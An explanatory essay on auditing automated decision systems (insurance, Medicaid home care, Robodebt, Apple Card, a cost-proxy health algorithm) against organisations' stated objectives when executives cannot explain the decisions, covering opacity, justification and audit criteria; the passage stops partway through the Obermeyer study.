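# Auditing an AI system's decisions against its stated objectives when the executives responsible cannot explain them

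## What is being audited, and what "cannot explain" means

Insurers, banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, matters such as whether an insurer pays for a hospital stay, how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, who receives a loan, and whose benefit claim goes to a fraud investigator. The organisation has usually stated what the software is for. It may also have bought the software largely to save money, and its executives may be unable to say why it turned a particular person down. Auditing such a system against its stated objective means gathering evidence about its decisions and comparing them with that objective. An auditor can do much of this even when nobody can explain how the software produces its results, though how much depends on what exactly they cannot explain.

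### The system and the audit

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or makes recommendations that staff usually follow. The definition includes recommendations because full automation is fairly rare. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that most so-called decision tools only produce a suggestion that somebody is free to ignore, but the decisions that follow are just as consequential. Canada's federal rules also cover recommendations. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they apply to any score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while deciding, even if the officer makes the final decision, and to rule-based software as well as machine learning. They exclude software that merely applies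 a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

The audit therefore also covers the people around the software, including the clerk who enters the diagnosis, the nurse who confirms the refusal and whoever picked the cut-off. Work on AI has mostly focused on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3 per cent targeted the whole system.

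The international standard ISO 9000, as quoted in ERA's *Audit* (a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they judge, and they must be able to report an unwelcome result.

An auditor can judge an organisation against its own policies, which ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list as possible audit criteria alongside laws and technical standards. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes an audit of this kind. The company pymetrics, which screened job applicants for employers, had committed itself to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. To assess whether the company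 kept that commitment, outside researchers examined whether its code tested for the rule correctly, whether demographic data had entered training, and whether a careless or malicious person could get round the checks. The company passed, with qualifications. If it had failed, the terms of the audit would have given it 30 days to fix the problems before the researchers published.

AI audits tend to be weakest on independence. The ISO definition allows an organisation to audit itself, provided the auditors have no responsibility for the activity being audited. An internal auditor whose promotion depends on the executive who bought the system may technically meet that definition and still be unable to report bad news. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders put little trust in self-audits, partly because organisations seldom publish the results. The aerospace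 industry expects external auditors, a traceable procedure under a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. Davis and colleagues find large gaps when they compare AI auditing with such expectations. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents they reviewed proposed a way of auditing without applying an existing one.

### Three objectives and an invented insurer

As a running example, a fictional insurer uses a model to handle requests for rehabilitation stays, the weeks of inpatient therapy that often follow a stroke or a broken hip. The model handles 100,000 requests a year and refuses 12,000. In its policy documents, the insurer commits to approving every stay that meets its coverage criteria and no others. The developers trained the model on past costs, and a high predicted cost makes the model more likely to refuse a request. The insurer ranks the managers who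 run the operation by how much they save.

That makes three different objectives. The stated objective is what the organisation says the system is for in policies, contracts, filings or letters to customers. Here it is to apply the coverage criteria. The training target is the quantity the developers built the model to predict or maximise. Here it is cost, which is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The rewarded objective is what the organisation pays, ranks or disciplines its staff, managers or vendors for, which at this insurer is savings.

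The stated objective, the model and the manager's incentives can favour different decisions, as two patients show. The first meets every criterion but needs a long, expensive stay. The stated objective favours approval, but the model tends to refuse, and refusing also helps the manager's ranking. The second wants a short, cheap stay that the criteria do not cover. The stated objective favours refusal, and the manager still gains by refusing, but the model tends to approve. A reviewer who looked only at the model would miss the manager's incentive to refuse both stays, and one who looked only at the bonus scheme would miss the model's tendency to approve cheap stays outside the criteria.

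Both kinds of mismatch are plausible. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a US health algorithm that forecast spending instead of need as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Miller, Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments*, report that a firm that reviews requests for care earns more under some of its contracts when it refuses more requests.

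Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after the institution has chosen its objective can produce impressive paperwork certifying an unjust policy. This is true of any audit against a stated objective. An insurer that openly promised to refuse its most expensive patients could pass one. The method is useful only because organisations rarely promise such things, and it is well suited to catching the less visible case in which an organisation promises to use medical criteria but its model uses financial ones. It also has a practical advantage, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe for individual disputes in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Most disagreements over automated decisions are negotiated and never reach a court, and a decision-maker finds it hard to dismiss a principle to which it has committed itself.

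The 12,000 refusals don't show whether the insurer keeps its promise. Some of those stays may have met the criteria, and some of the 88,000 approved stays may not have. Nobody at the insurer knows how many of either there were. When a patient's family asks why the model refused a stay, the executives cannot answer.

### Four ways of being unable to explain

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites the complaint that decision-makers cannot defend such systems in public or in court because they do not know how the systems work. "Do not know" can describe several different situations, and an auditor who does not distinguish them will do the wrong work.

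The usual starting point is Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of people who cannot read code, and an opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it runs. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated them to match each form to a remedy. Her list suits a member of the public looking in from outside. It needs adjusting for executives looking at their own system, because they have the authority to demand answers and to order staff to keep records, and may have done neither.

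Often executives cannot explain a system because they never asked how it works. The board may have approved the purchase and seen a savings figure every quarter since, while an engineer at the company could tell them in an afternoon that the model predicts cost. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that opacity is always relative to a person, so a system may be opaque to its user but not to its programmer. In these cases, the auditor interviews staff and reads the design specification, the test reports, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the system. This work is cheap, and its findings are mostly about management.

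Executives may be unable to explain a system's decisions because its vendor is withholding the details. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a company's proprietary software and used the ratings in decisions about dismissals and merit pay. According to Kun, neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district stopped using the software about ten years after introducing it. In such cases, the auditor needs to find out what access the contract allows, what a regulator can compel, and what the vendor will show under a confidentiality agreement. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public contracts to guarantee documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing from the start. If the vendor still refuses access, the auditor can test the system from outside by submitting cases and studying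 the outputs. The customer also normally holds its own requests and refusal letters, whatever the vendor keeps secret.

Missing records are a different problem, because cooperation cannot restore them. If the insurer overwrote last spring's version of the model, for example, nobody can rerun last spring's decisions. Verma and colleagues report that many AI developers regard documentation as slow and optional, and that poor logging is a common obstacle to audits. According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to what material, and with what limits. Brandes examined 25 public statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it with Brandes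 checking the results, but it comes from a field where European law requires a statement of reasons. An auditor who finds records missing reconstructs what they can from medical files, letters and software archives, gets proper logging started at once, and reports the gap as a finding.

Finally, the model may be too complex for anyone to trace. Even with complete documents, a helpful vendor and competent engineers, no one can follow how millions of numerical settings combine to turn one patient's file into a refusal. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates this intrinsic opacity from the accidental kind, which comes from secrecy or bad paperwork, and argues that organisations should reduce the accidental kind but can only manage the intrinsic kind. An auditor manages it by studying the model's behaviour, either by having qualified people decide a sample of the same cases afresh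 or by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the decision changes.

These situations can overlap. For example, a vendor's model may be complex and also have no logs. Complexity is the most comfortable explanation because it makes the executives' ignorance nobody's fault, so an auditor should be slow to accept it. At the fictional insurer, it would be a poor explanation even if the model were complex, because anyone can learn from the specification that the training target was cost, without tracing the model's calculations.

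### Explanation, justification and record

Suppose one of the 12,000 refusals concerns a woman recovering from a stroke. A record contains the data in her request, the version of the model, the score, the refusal, and the name of the nurse who confirmed it. An explanation gives the reason the model produced its output, perhaps that her predicted cost pushed the score past the cut-off. A justification gives reasons to think the refusal was right, and under the stated objective those reasons must show that her stay did not meet the criteria.

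Some scholars use "justification" less strictly. Tajouri and colleagues use it to mean reasons intended to make a decision acceptable, particularly to the person affected by it. But people sometimes accept bad reasons, so an audit has to check whether the reasons are sound. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which favours justification over technical explanation in credit scoring, concedes that software can now produce justifications that are only "seemingly convincing".

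Being able to explain a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for justifying it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can explain this penalty, but nobody can justify it. Their example of the reverse is paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades with good reason even though they still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. They also compare the reviewer of an algorithm to an appeal judge, who looks only for errors and for soundness in the stated reasons, not for the trial judge's true motives. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

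The argument is persuasive, but it helps the insurer less than it might seem. Trust in a medicine whose mechanism is obscure rests on trials and the institutions that check them, and the insurer's model lacks that support until someone tests it in an equivalent way. The appeal judge also has a written judgment to read, but there is none for the model's decisions.

The insurer also cannot supply the missing reasons by hiring doctors to write justifications for old refusals. American courts reviewing a government agency's decision consider only the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes applies this principle to decision records because a reader cannot tell an honest account written later from a rationalisation. The same suspicion is reasonable for an insurer, even though it is not an agency. A doctor's letter written two years after a refusal can help show whether the refusal was correct,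 but not whether the insurer had grounds for it at the time. Even a complete and truthful record can describe a mistaken decision. A record can also be false and still pass every automatic check that Brandes devised, so an auditor has to check it against outside evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues define two senses of "correct" that fit the insurer closely. Let *y* be 1 if a stay meets the criteria and 0 if it does not. A decision is normatively correct if the insurer approves when *y* = 1 and refuses when *y* = 0. But *y* may be uncertain when a request arrives. A careful reviewer has some information *x* about the patient, which gives a probability *p*(*x*) that the stay qualifies, and the insurer has chosen a threshold *t* above which it will approve. A decision is epistemically correct if the insurer approves when *p*(*x*) > *t* and refuses otherwise. Such a decision is right given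 the evidence, but it will sometimes be normatively incorrect. The system works with an estimate of *p* and with recorded data that may contain errors.

A wrongful refusal can therefore come from a file with too little information, a strict threshold, a poor estimate or a mistyped diagnosis, and each needs a different fix. The insurer has a more basic problem than a poor estimate of *p*, because its developers trained the model to predict cost instead. Better engineering would improve the cost forecasts but would not make the model estimate *p*.

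None of this testing requires an explanation of the model. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently, whether or not the system is explainable, although they also count black-box models among the serious obstacles to auditing. Both positions are reasonable. A doctor with the patient's file and the coverage criteria can judge whether the stay qualified without seeing the model, and an auditor with a reliable log can establish what the insurer did with the request. Without an explanation, it is much harder to know why the model makes errors in some cases and not others, or whether errors will stay as frequent once the patients change.

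## Why unexplained decisions from a cost-saving system are a governance problem

The fictional insurer could refuse thousands of stays it had promised to cover, and its own figures would show only savings. The savings appear immediately, while the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on a patient and her family, who will probably never appeal. An executive who cannot explain the refusals will probably miss a problem that she might have noticed if she understood them.

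### How wrongful refusals stay hidden

If each refused stay would have cost the insurer $20,000, its 12,000 refusals would save $240 million a year. It would report that full amount if every refusal were correct. If instead 3,000 of the refused patients met the coverage criteria, but only 2 per cent of those 3,000 appealed and all of them won, the insurer would pay for 60 stays, at a cost of $1.2 million, and report savings of $238.8 million. A quarter of its refusals would be wrong, but its reported savings would be only half of one per cent lower. Patients suing the American insurer UnitedHealth allege that it counted on few people appealing.

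A wrongful approval is much easier to notice than a wrongful refusal. If the model approves a stay that the criteria do not cover, the insurer receives a bill for $20,000, and it employs people to question bills. They may respond by tightening the cut-off. Nobody loosens it after a wrongful refusal, because no bill arrives. Over several rounds, the system drifts towards refusing more, even if nobody at the company wants to turn away patients who qualify. An approved stay also leaves a record of how long the patient needed and how well she recovered, but after a refusal the insurer cannot see what the therapy would have done.

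A refusal can also cost the insurer money. A stroke patient who goes home too early may fall and return to hospital, and the same insurer may have to pay. But that bill comes out of a different budget, perhaps after the patient has changed insurers, and it only serves as a warning if somebody connects it to the refusal. Other consequences never reach the organisation. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that a system can reduce an organisation's administrative costs by moving the delay, paperwork and expense of appeals onto applicants, and they want auditors to count these burdens as part of the system's performance.

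An executive who knows that the developers trained the model to predict cost has a reason to look for wrongful refusals among expensive patients, even before anyone appeals. Without that knowledge, she has only the savings figure, which rises with every refusal, justified or not, so she cannot tell whether the system is efficient or is breaking the company's promise. The refusals may still be correct, and she could check without an explanation by asking doctors to decide a sample of the cases afresh. The governance problem is that she has neither an explanation nor such a review, and nothing in her reports gives her a reason to ask for either.

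*The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) describes a similar imbalance. Organisations see the gains from automation on schedule, but nobody has the job of reporting that experienced staff have left and taken their understanding of past decisions with them. The paper's example is Danske Bank, where the Danish financial regulator found that poor documentation had left the boards unable to answer its questions. Danske's scandal concerned money laundering, not automated decisions, so it is evidence of how regulators treat directors who cannot answer their questions, but it doesn't show whether software makes such directors more common.

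### Reasons and blame

An insurer that refuses to cover a patient's stay owes her a reason she can dispute, even if its model makes few errors. If the letter says only that her stay did not qualify, she cannot tell whether somebody mistyped her diagnosis. Kun defines accountability as a relationship with a forum, such as a regulator, that can demand information about an action, discuss it with whoever is responsible, and impose a sanction. An executive who cannot explain the refusal can give the forum little of the information it needs to discuss the decision or impose a sanction.

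Appeals lose much of their value when decisions are unexplained. Around 2011, Idaho began using a new formula to set the budgets of people with severe disabilities, and some fell by as much as 42 per cent. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch sued. Its legal director, Richard Eppink, said that the people who heard appeals could not understand the formula either and thought they had no authority to question the result.

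Blame for a failure can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She compares these operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

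At the insurer, the nurse who confirms refusals may have a few minutes for each file and a manager whose ranking depends on savings, but her name is on the decision. If a refusal becomes a scandal, an executive who cannot explain the model can still blame her.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

For about seventeen years, state nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgement with an algorithm. According to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Supreme Court of Arkansas, 2017), a nurse completed a 286-question assessment, and the algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers. The department set the weekly hours for each tier, from 6 to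 81, and nurses could not move anyone to another tier. A month before the change, the department had told beneficiaries in writing that they would continue to receive the same services.

Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours of care a week to 19. She testified that she went without food and had to stay in soiled clothing. She and six others sued in state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. Their experience was not typical of the programme. By the plaintiffs' own figures, the new method had reduced hours for 47 per cent of beneficiaries by May 2016 and raised them for 43 per cent. Those shares do not show whether total hours fell. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it made the change for the sake of objectivity. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding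 that the state would use an objective tool.

So the Arkansas case clearly shows officials failing to notice errors that gave people too few hours of care, but it doesn't clearly show cost-cutting. The Markup (2020) reports that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, and that the mistakes came to light only through a lawsuit. At a federal trial in October 2016, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas asked an expert witness to work out one plaintiff's category himself from her assessment. The witness, Brant Fries, was president of interRAI, the research network that designed the algorithm. He looked over her numbers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

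The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages. Either nobody at the department had worked through a case by hand, or nobody who did had spotted the fault. Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, though he disputed that it was an error. New York used the same version of the algorithm. The vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was a mistake.

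Appeals had not exposed either problem. De Liban says that at one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. In internal emails about the cerebral palsy error, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts, though one official later argued for compensation. A patient could hardly have appealed against a coding fault that the department itself had not found.

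The courts objected to how the state explained and adopted the algorithm, but none ruled that it was inaccurate. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for the state on the claim that ascertainable standards were lacking, but against it on the adequacy of its notices. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, the judge held that the department had not adequately explained the reduction in writing. A hearing officer had already reached the same conclusion in another beneficiary's appeal. The state courts objected to how the department had announced the new rule, and in May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule properly.

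The replacement was less complex. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the replacement found 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their services before they could appeal. The state eventually settled a further lawsuit for almost $500,000, and only then agreed, among other things, to keep track of key statistics.

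Elish's prediction does poorly here. Nurses told patients that the decision was the computer's, and the lawyers sued senior officials.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder test, because anyone could explain how it worked. A Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, describes a programme for recovering welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The programme relied heavily on income averaging, which assumes that a person earned their annual income evenly across the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students.

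An example with invented rates shows the size of the mistake. A student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims no benefit. The rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. That income would have reduced her benefit by A$400 a fortnight, so the calculation produces a false debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200.

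The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Each false debt that somebody paid counted as a success because the scheme's purpose was to recover money. The scheme closely matches the fictional insurer in this respect.

But the scheme did face heavy public criticism from outside the department by the end of 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members struck down income averaging in numerous decisions. The government kept using income averaging until November 2019. The Commission's preface, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times in *Report* (2023), describes how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and how some of them colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. One-sided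 feedback can keep an organisation from hearing about its errors, but these officials ignored errors they had heard about, and the pressure to save money is the better explanation for that.

Some of Robodebt's projected savings were not real. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devoted a chapter to the scheme's economic costs, including "the unreality of its projected savings" and the expense of administration, inquiries and a class action. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. These costs appeared in the public accounts years after the decisions that caused them.

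In Australia, too, senior people were blamed. The Standard reports that the Commission used a sealed chapter to refer key figures for possible civil and criminal proceedings. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Both actions followed an inquiry with a budget of about A$30 million. Most wrongful refusals will never get such an inquiry, so Arkansas and Robodebt may be a poor guide to who takes the blame in cases that attract less attention.

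### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Other customers made similar complaints, and many people suspected that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (2021), in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, found no unlawful discrimination. It ran a regression analysis on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. When the department asked the bank to explain its decisions on everyone who had complained to the department, the bank could identify the factors in each case, such as income, debt or missed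 payments. Partners who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, and US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit. But the agent's inability to explain a limit turned out to be weak evidence about whether the limit was fair.

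An auditor should not treat an executive's poor answers as proof that a system is at fault. The Goldman Sachs case is only partly comparable to the insurer's, because Goldman could explain its decisions once a regulator asked. The regulator tested for discrimination but not for whether the credit limits were right, and it published no regression results that outsiders could check.

For some months the bank also offered cards with limits of up to $2,500 to some applicants it would otherwise have refused for lack of a credit history, using their record of Apple purchases as extra evidence. It ended the programme after concluding that the extra data did not make its decisions more accurate. A lender that approves a few people it would normally refuse can see whether they repay, which it usually cannot find out after a refusal. A similar approach could help the insurer.

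Later enforcement against Apple and Goldman Sachs concerned other parts of the business. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that they had misled customers about an instalment plan for Apple devices. It ordered Goldman Sachs to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million in redress, and fined Apple $25 million. The bureau ended the order against Apple in September 2025.

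PYMNTS, in *CFPB Orders Apple, Goldman Sachs to Pay $90 Million*, reports that Goldman's board had heard before the launch that critical systems for handling disputes were "not fully ready". The partnership agreement allowed Apple to charge the bank $25 million for each 90-day delay the bank caused. Customers whose disputes went wrong had no comparable way to charge the bank. This is the same imbalance as at the insurer, though here it had nothing to do with an inexplicable algorithm.

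### The case for accuracy over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, much as Babic and colleagues do with paracetamol. Medical theories that seem to explain why a treatment should work are often incomplete or wrong. London therefore thinks that demanding explainable systems can harm patients if it leads hospitals to use less accurate ones.

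The insurer's patients could face the same trade-off if a new model that nobody could explain wrongly refused only 500 people a year, while nurses who could give a reason for every decision wrongly refused 2,000. Most patients would surely prefer the model, because choosing the nurses would deny another 1,500 people a year care they were entitled to.

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold AI to a standard that human deciders do not meet. A judge cannot report what happened in her brain, and the reasons people give for their decisions may be rationalisations. People normally accept explanations from one another that cite beliefs, aims and relevant considerations. Zerilli and colleagues see no good reason to demand a more detailed kind of explanation from a machine.

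Home care gives this view some support. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when Arkansas considered returning to nurses' discretion, a federal Medicaid official replied that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology". Human assessment can also produce one-sided feedback. Nebraska used to reassess people with developmental disabilities only when the team planning their care asked for it. *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, 2026) observes that nobody had an incentive to ask when a person's needs had fallen, so the old process was more likely to detect increases. Missed decreases favoured the people receiving care, but they cost the state money while other families were waiting for help.

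Evidence about results can replace an explanation only if that evidence exists, as it does for aspirin. Fries defended the Arkansas algorithm's complexity by saying, "My washing machine isn't simple." The owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, but Arkansas had no equally easy way to see whether people were getting the care they needed.

The interRAI network tests its assessment instruments extensively, but those tests could not have revealed a bad allocation of hours or a coding error in Arkansas's system. The state itself chose how many hours each tier received, and the vendor then coded part of the algorithm incorrectly.

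Nebraska has used related interRAI assessments to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities since July 2025. Of the first 4,570 people reassessed, 53 per cent stayed in the same funding tier, 24 per cent moved up and 17 per cent moved down. The department takes this as a sign that the assessment generally gives people suitable funding, but it also considers the old process lopsided, so agreement with the old tiers is weak evidence of accuracy. Supervisors now provide a better safeguard by reviewing every assessment that would reduce someone's funding or services. They check that the records support the answers and that staff followed the procedure. This should catch many individual mistakes but could miss a fault in the formula.

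In August 2026, thirteen months after the launch, the department announced plans for an outside review of the tool's reliability and validity. *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (Dunker, 2026) names the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as the reviewer. By contrast, the law professor Jennifer Oliva argues that regulators should require safety checks before a health insurer uses AI to approve, deny or shorten care (The Regulatory Review, *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*).

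### What evidence about results leaves out

The main worry about the insurer is that nobody knows whether its savings come from wrongful refusals. Good evidence about results would settle that question, but it would not give patients enough information to contest their refusals. If the 3,000 wrongful refusals were the model's only mistakes, it would be right in 97 per cent of all cases, yet a quarter of the people it refused would still have qualified. Even if the insurer published the error rate for refusals alone, a refused patient would not know whether hers was one of the mistakes. To contest the refusal, she needs to know which criterion she supposedly failed and what information the insurer relied on.

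Zerilli and colleagues' standard does not excuse the insurer from providing this. If a nurse refused a stay and could say only that it looked expensive, nobody would accept her answer under the stated objective. The comparison with people also leaves out how errors spread. A nurse who misjudges the effects of diabetes makes that mistake with her own patients, and a colleague may judge the next case differently. In Arkansas, the vendor's coding mistakes affected hundreds of people in the same way.

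Past accuracy can also be misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma as urgent and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Testing the system on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. Researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule the system had learned.

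Some decisions have no independent right answer to measure accuracy against. How many hours of help Louella Jones should receive depends partly on her condition and partly on how much Arkansas is willing to spend on people like her. An agency can defend that spending decision only by giving reasons for it.

The incentives that hide the insurer's errors also discourage measuring them, because a manager ranked on savings has little reason to commission a study that might find 3,000 wrongful refusals. Gathering the evidence is also not enough if the people who receive it can keep using the system, since Robodebt continued for years after tribunals had begun to reject its method. London's argument is a good defence of an opaque system only if someone who does not gain from the savings checks the results and has the power to stop the system.

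## Turning the stated objective into tests

The insurer's promise to approve every stay that meets the coverage criteria, and no others, is too vague to check results against. It doesn't specify who judges whether a stay met the criteria or how many mistakes would break the promise. An auditor should settle both points before seeing any results. This involves collecting the organisation's statements of purpose, identifying the training target and what staff and vendors are rewarded for, listing where these conflict, and writing measurable criteria with a pass mark for each.

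### From a promise to a pass mark

The auditor should read the organisation's staff instructions and the board paper that approved the purchase, as well as what the organisation tells customers and regulators. The auditor copies the exact wording of each statement of purpose, with its date and intended reader, because organisations often describe the same system differently to different people. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit described below, gives two purposes on one page. The main text describes the goal of the company's care reviews as appropriate care in the most appropriate setting at the appropriate time. A footnote adds that Congress designed this kind of private health plan to reduce spending. The two purposes are compatible if the savings come from avoiding care that patients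 don't need, which an auditor can test. If two statements conflict, the auditor should give priority to the promise made to the people affected, who may have paid premiums because of it.

The auditor should identify the training target from the design documents or an engineer, not from the product's name, because a vendor can sell a forecast of spending as a "risk score". The auditor also needs to know who chose the cut-off and why. If the fictional insurer set its cut-off to refuse 12 per cent of requests to meet a savings budget, the budget determined how many patients lost their stays, whatever the model was predicting.

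Bonus schemes, manager rankings, appraisal forms and vendors' contracts show what the organisation rewards. Auditors can also ask what happened to the last few people who approved more than their colleagues did, because people may have lost their jobs for missing a target that looks harmless on an appraisal form.

After writing down all three objectives, the auditor lists the kinds of case in which they conflict, such as expensive stays that qualify and cheap ones that do not. The tests need many of these cases. The auditor learns little when the model approves a cheap stay that qualifies, because it would do so whether it was following the criteria or cost.

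The table lists criteria for the insurer, with invented pass marks. It also covers a second promise, made in the refusal letters, that a nurse has reviewed the patient's file. Three of the measures use blind re-review, in which a qualified person decides a sampled case without seeing the system's decision.

| The insurer's promise | What pulls against it | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every stay that meets the criteria | The model tends to refuse costly stays, and managers gain from every refusal | Share of refused stays that qualify on blind re-review | At most 5 per cent |
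| Approve no other stays | The model tends to approve cheap stays | Share of approved stays that fail the criteria on blind re-review | At most 5 per cent |
| Decide by the criteria alone | The developers trained the model on cost | Gap in refusal rates between costly and cheap stays, among stays that qualify on blind re-review | At most 2 percentage points |
| Have a nurse review the file before a refusal | Nurses have a few minutes per file, and their managers' rankings depend on savings | Share of refusals in which the nurse opened the medical file before confirming | At least 99 per cent |

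Taken literally, a promise to approve every qualifying stay allows no errors. No reviewer could meet that standard, because doctors who apply the same criteria sometimes disagree. The auditor can have two doctors decide the same cases independently, then set a pass mark that allows the system to err at least as often as the doctors disagree.

The pass mark is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and the board should make it. Accepting a 5 per cent error rate in both refusals and approvals means wrongly refusing up to 600 patients a year and paying for up to 4,400 stays outside the criteria. Directors can decide whether to take responsibility for those numbers even if they cannot explain the model.

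If the auditor chose the measures after seeing the results, almost any system could pass. With 3,000 wrongful refusals, the insurer could fail the first test in the table and still pass a test of 95 per cent overall accuracy. The auditor should therefore date the criteria and have the board sign them before seeing the results. The criteria should also cover how to count borderline cases and what happens if the sample is too small to tell a pass from a fail.

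Criteria fixed early can miss faults that nobody has imagined. Nobody in Arkansas would have thought to list "the software mishandles diabetes" in advance. An auditor who finds such a fault should report it, state that the original plan did not cover it, and check for it in new cases.

### Predicting cost in place of need

A system can do well on its training target and badly on its stated objective. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. It examines commercial software that helped a large American hospital choose patients for a programme meant to give extra care to people with complex health needs.

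The software predicted a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients for 2013 to 2015, so they could check whether people with the same score were equally ill.

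At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings at the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically referred patients rose from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

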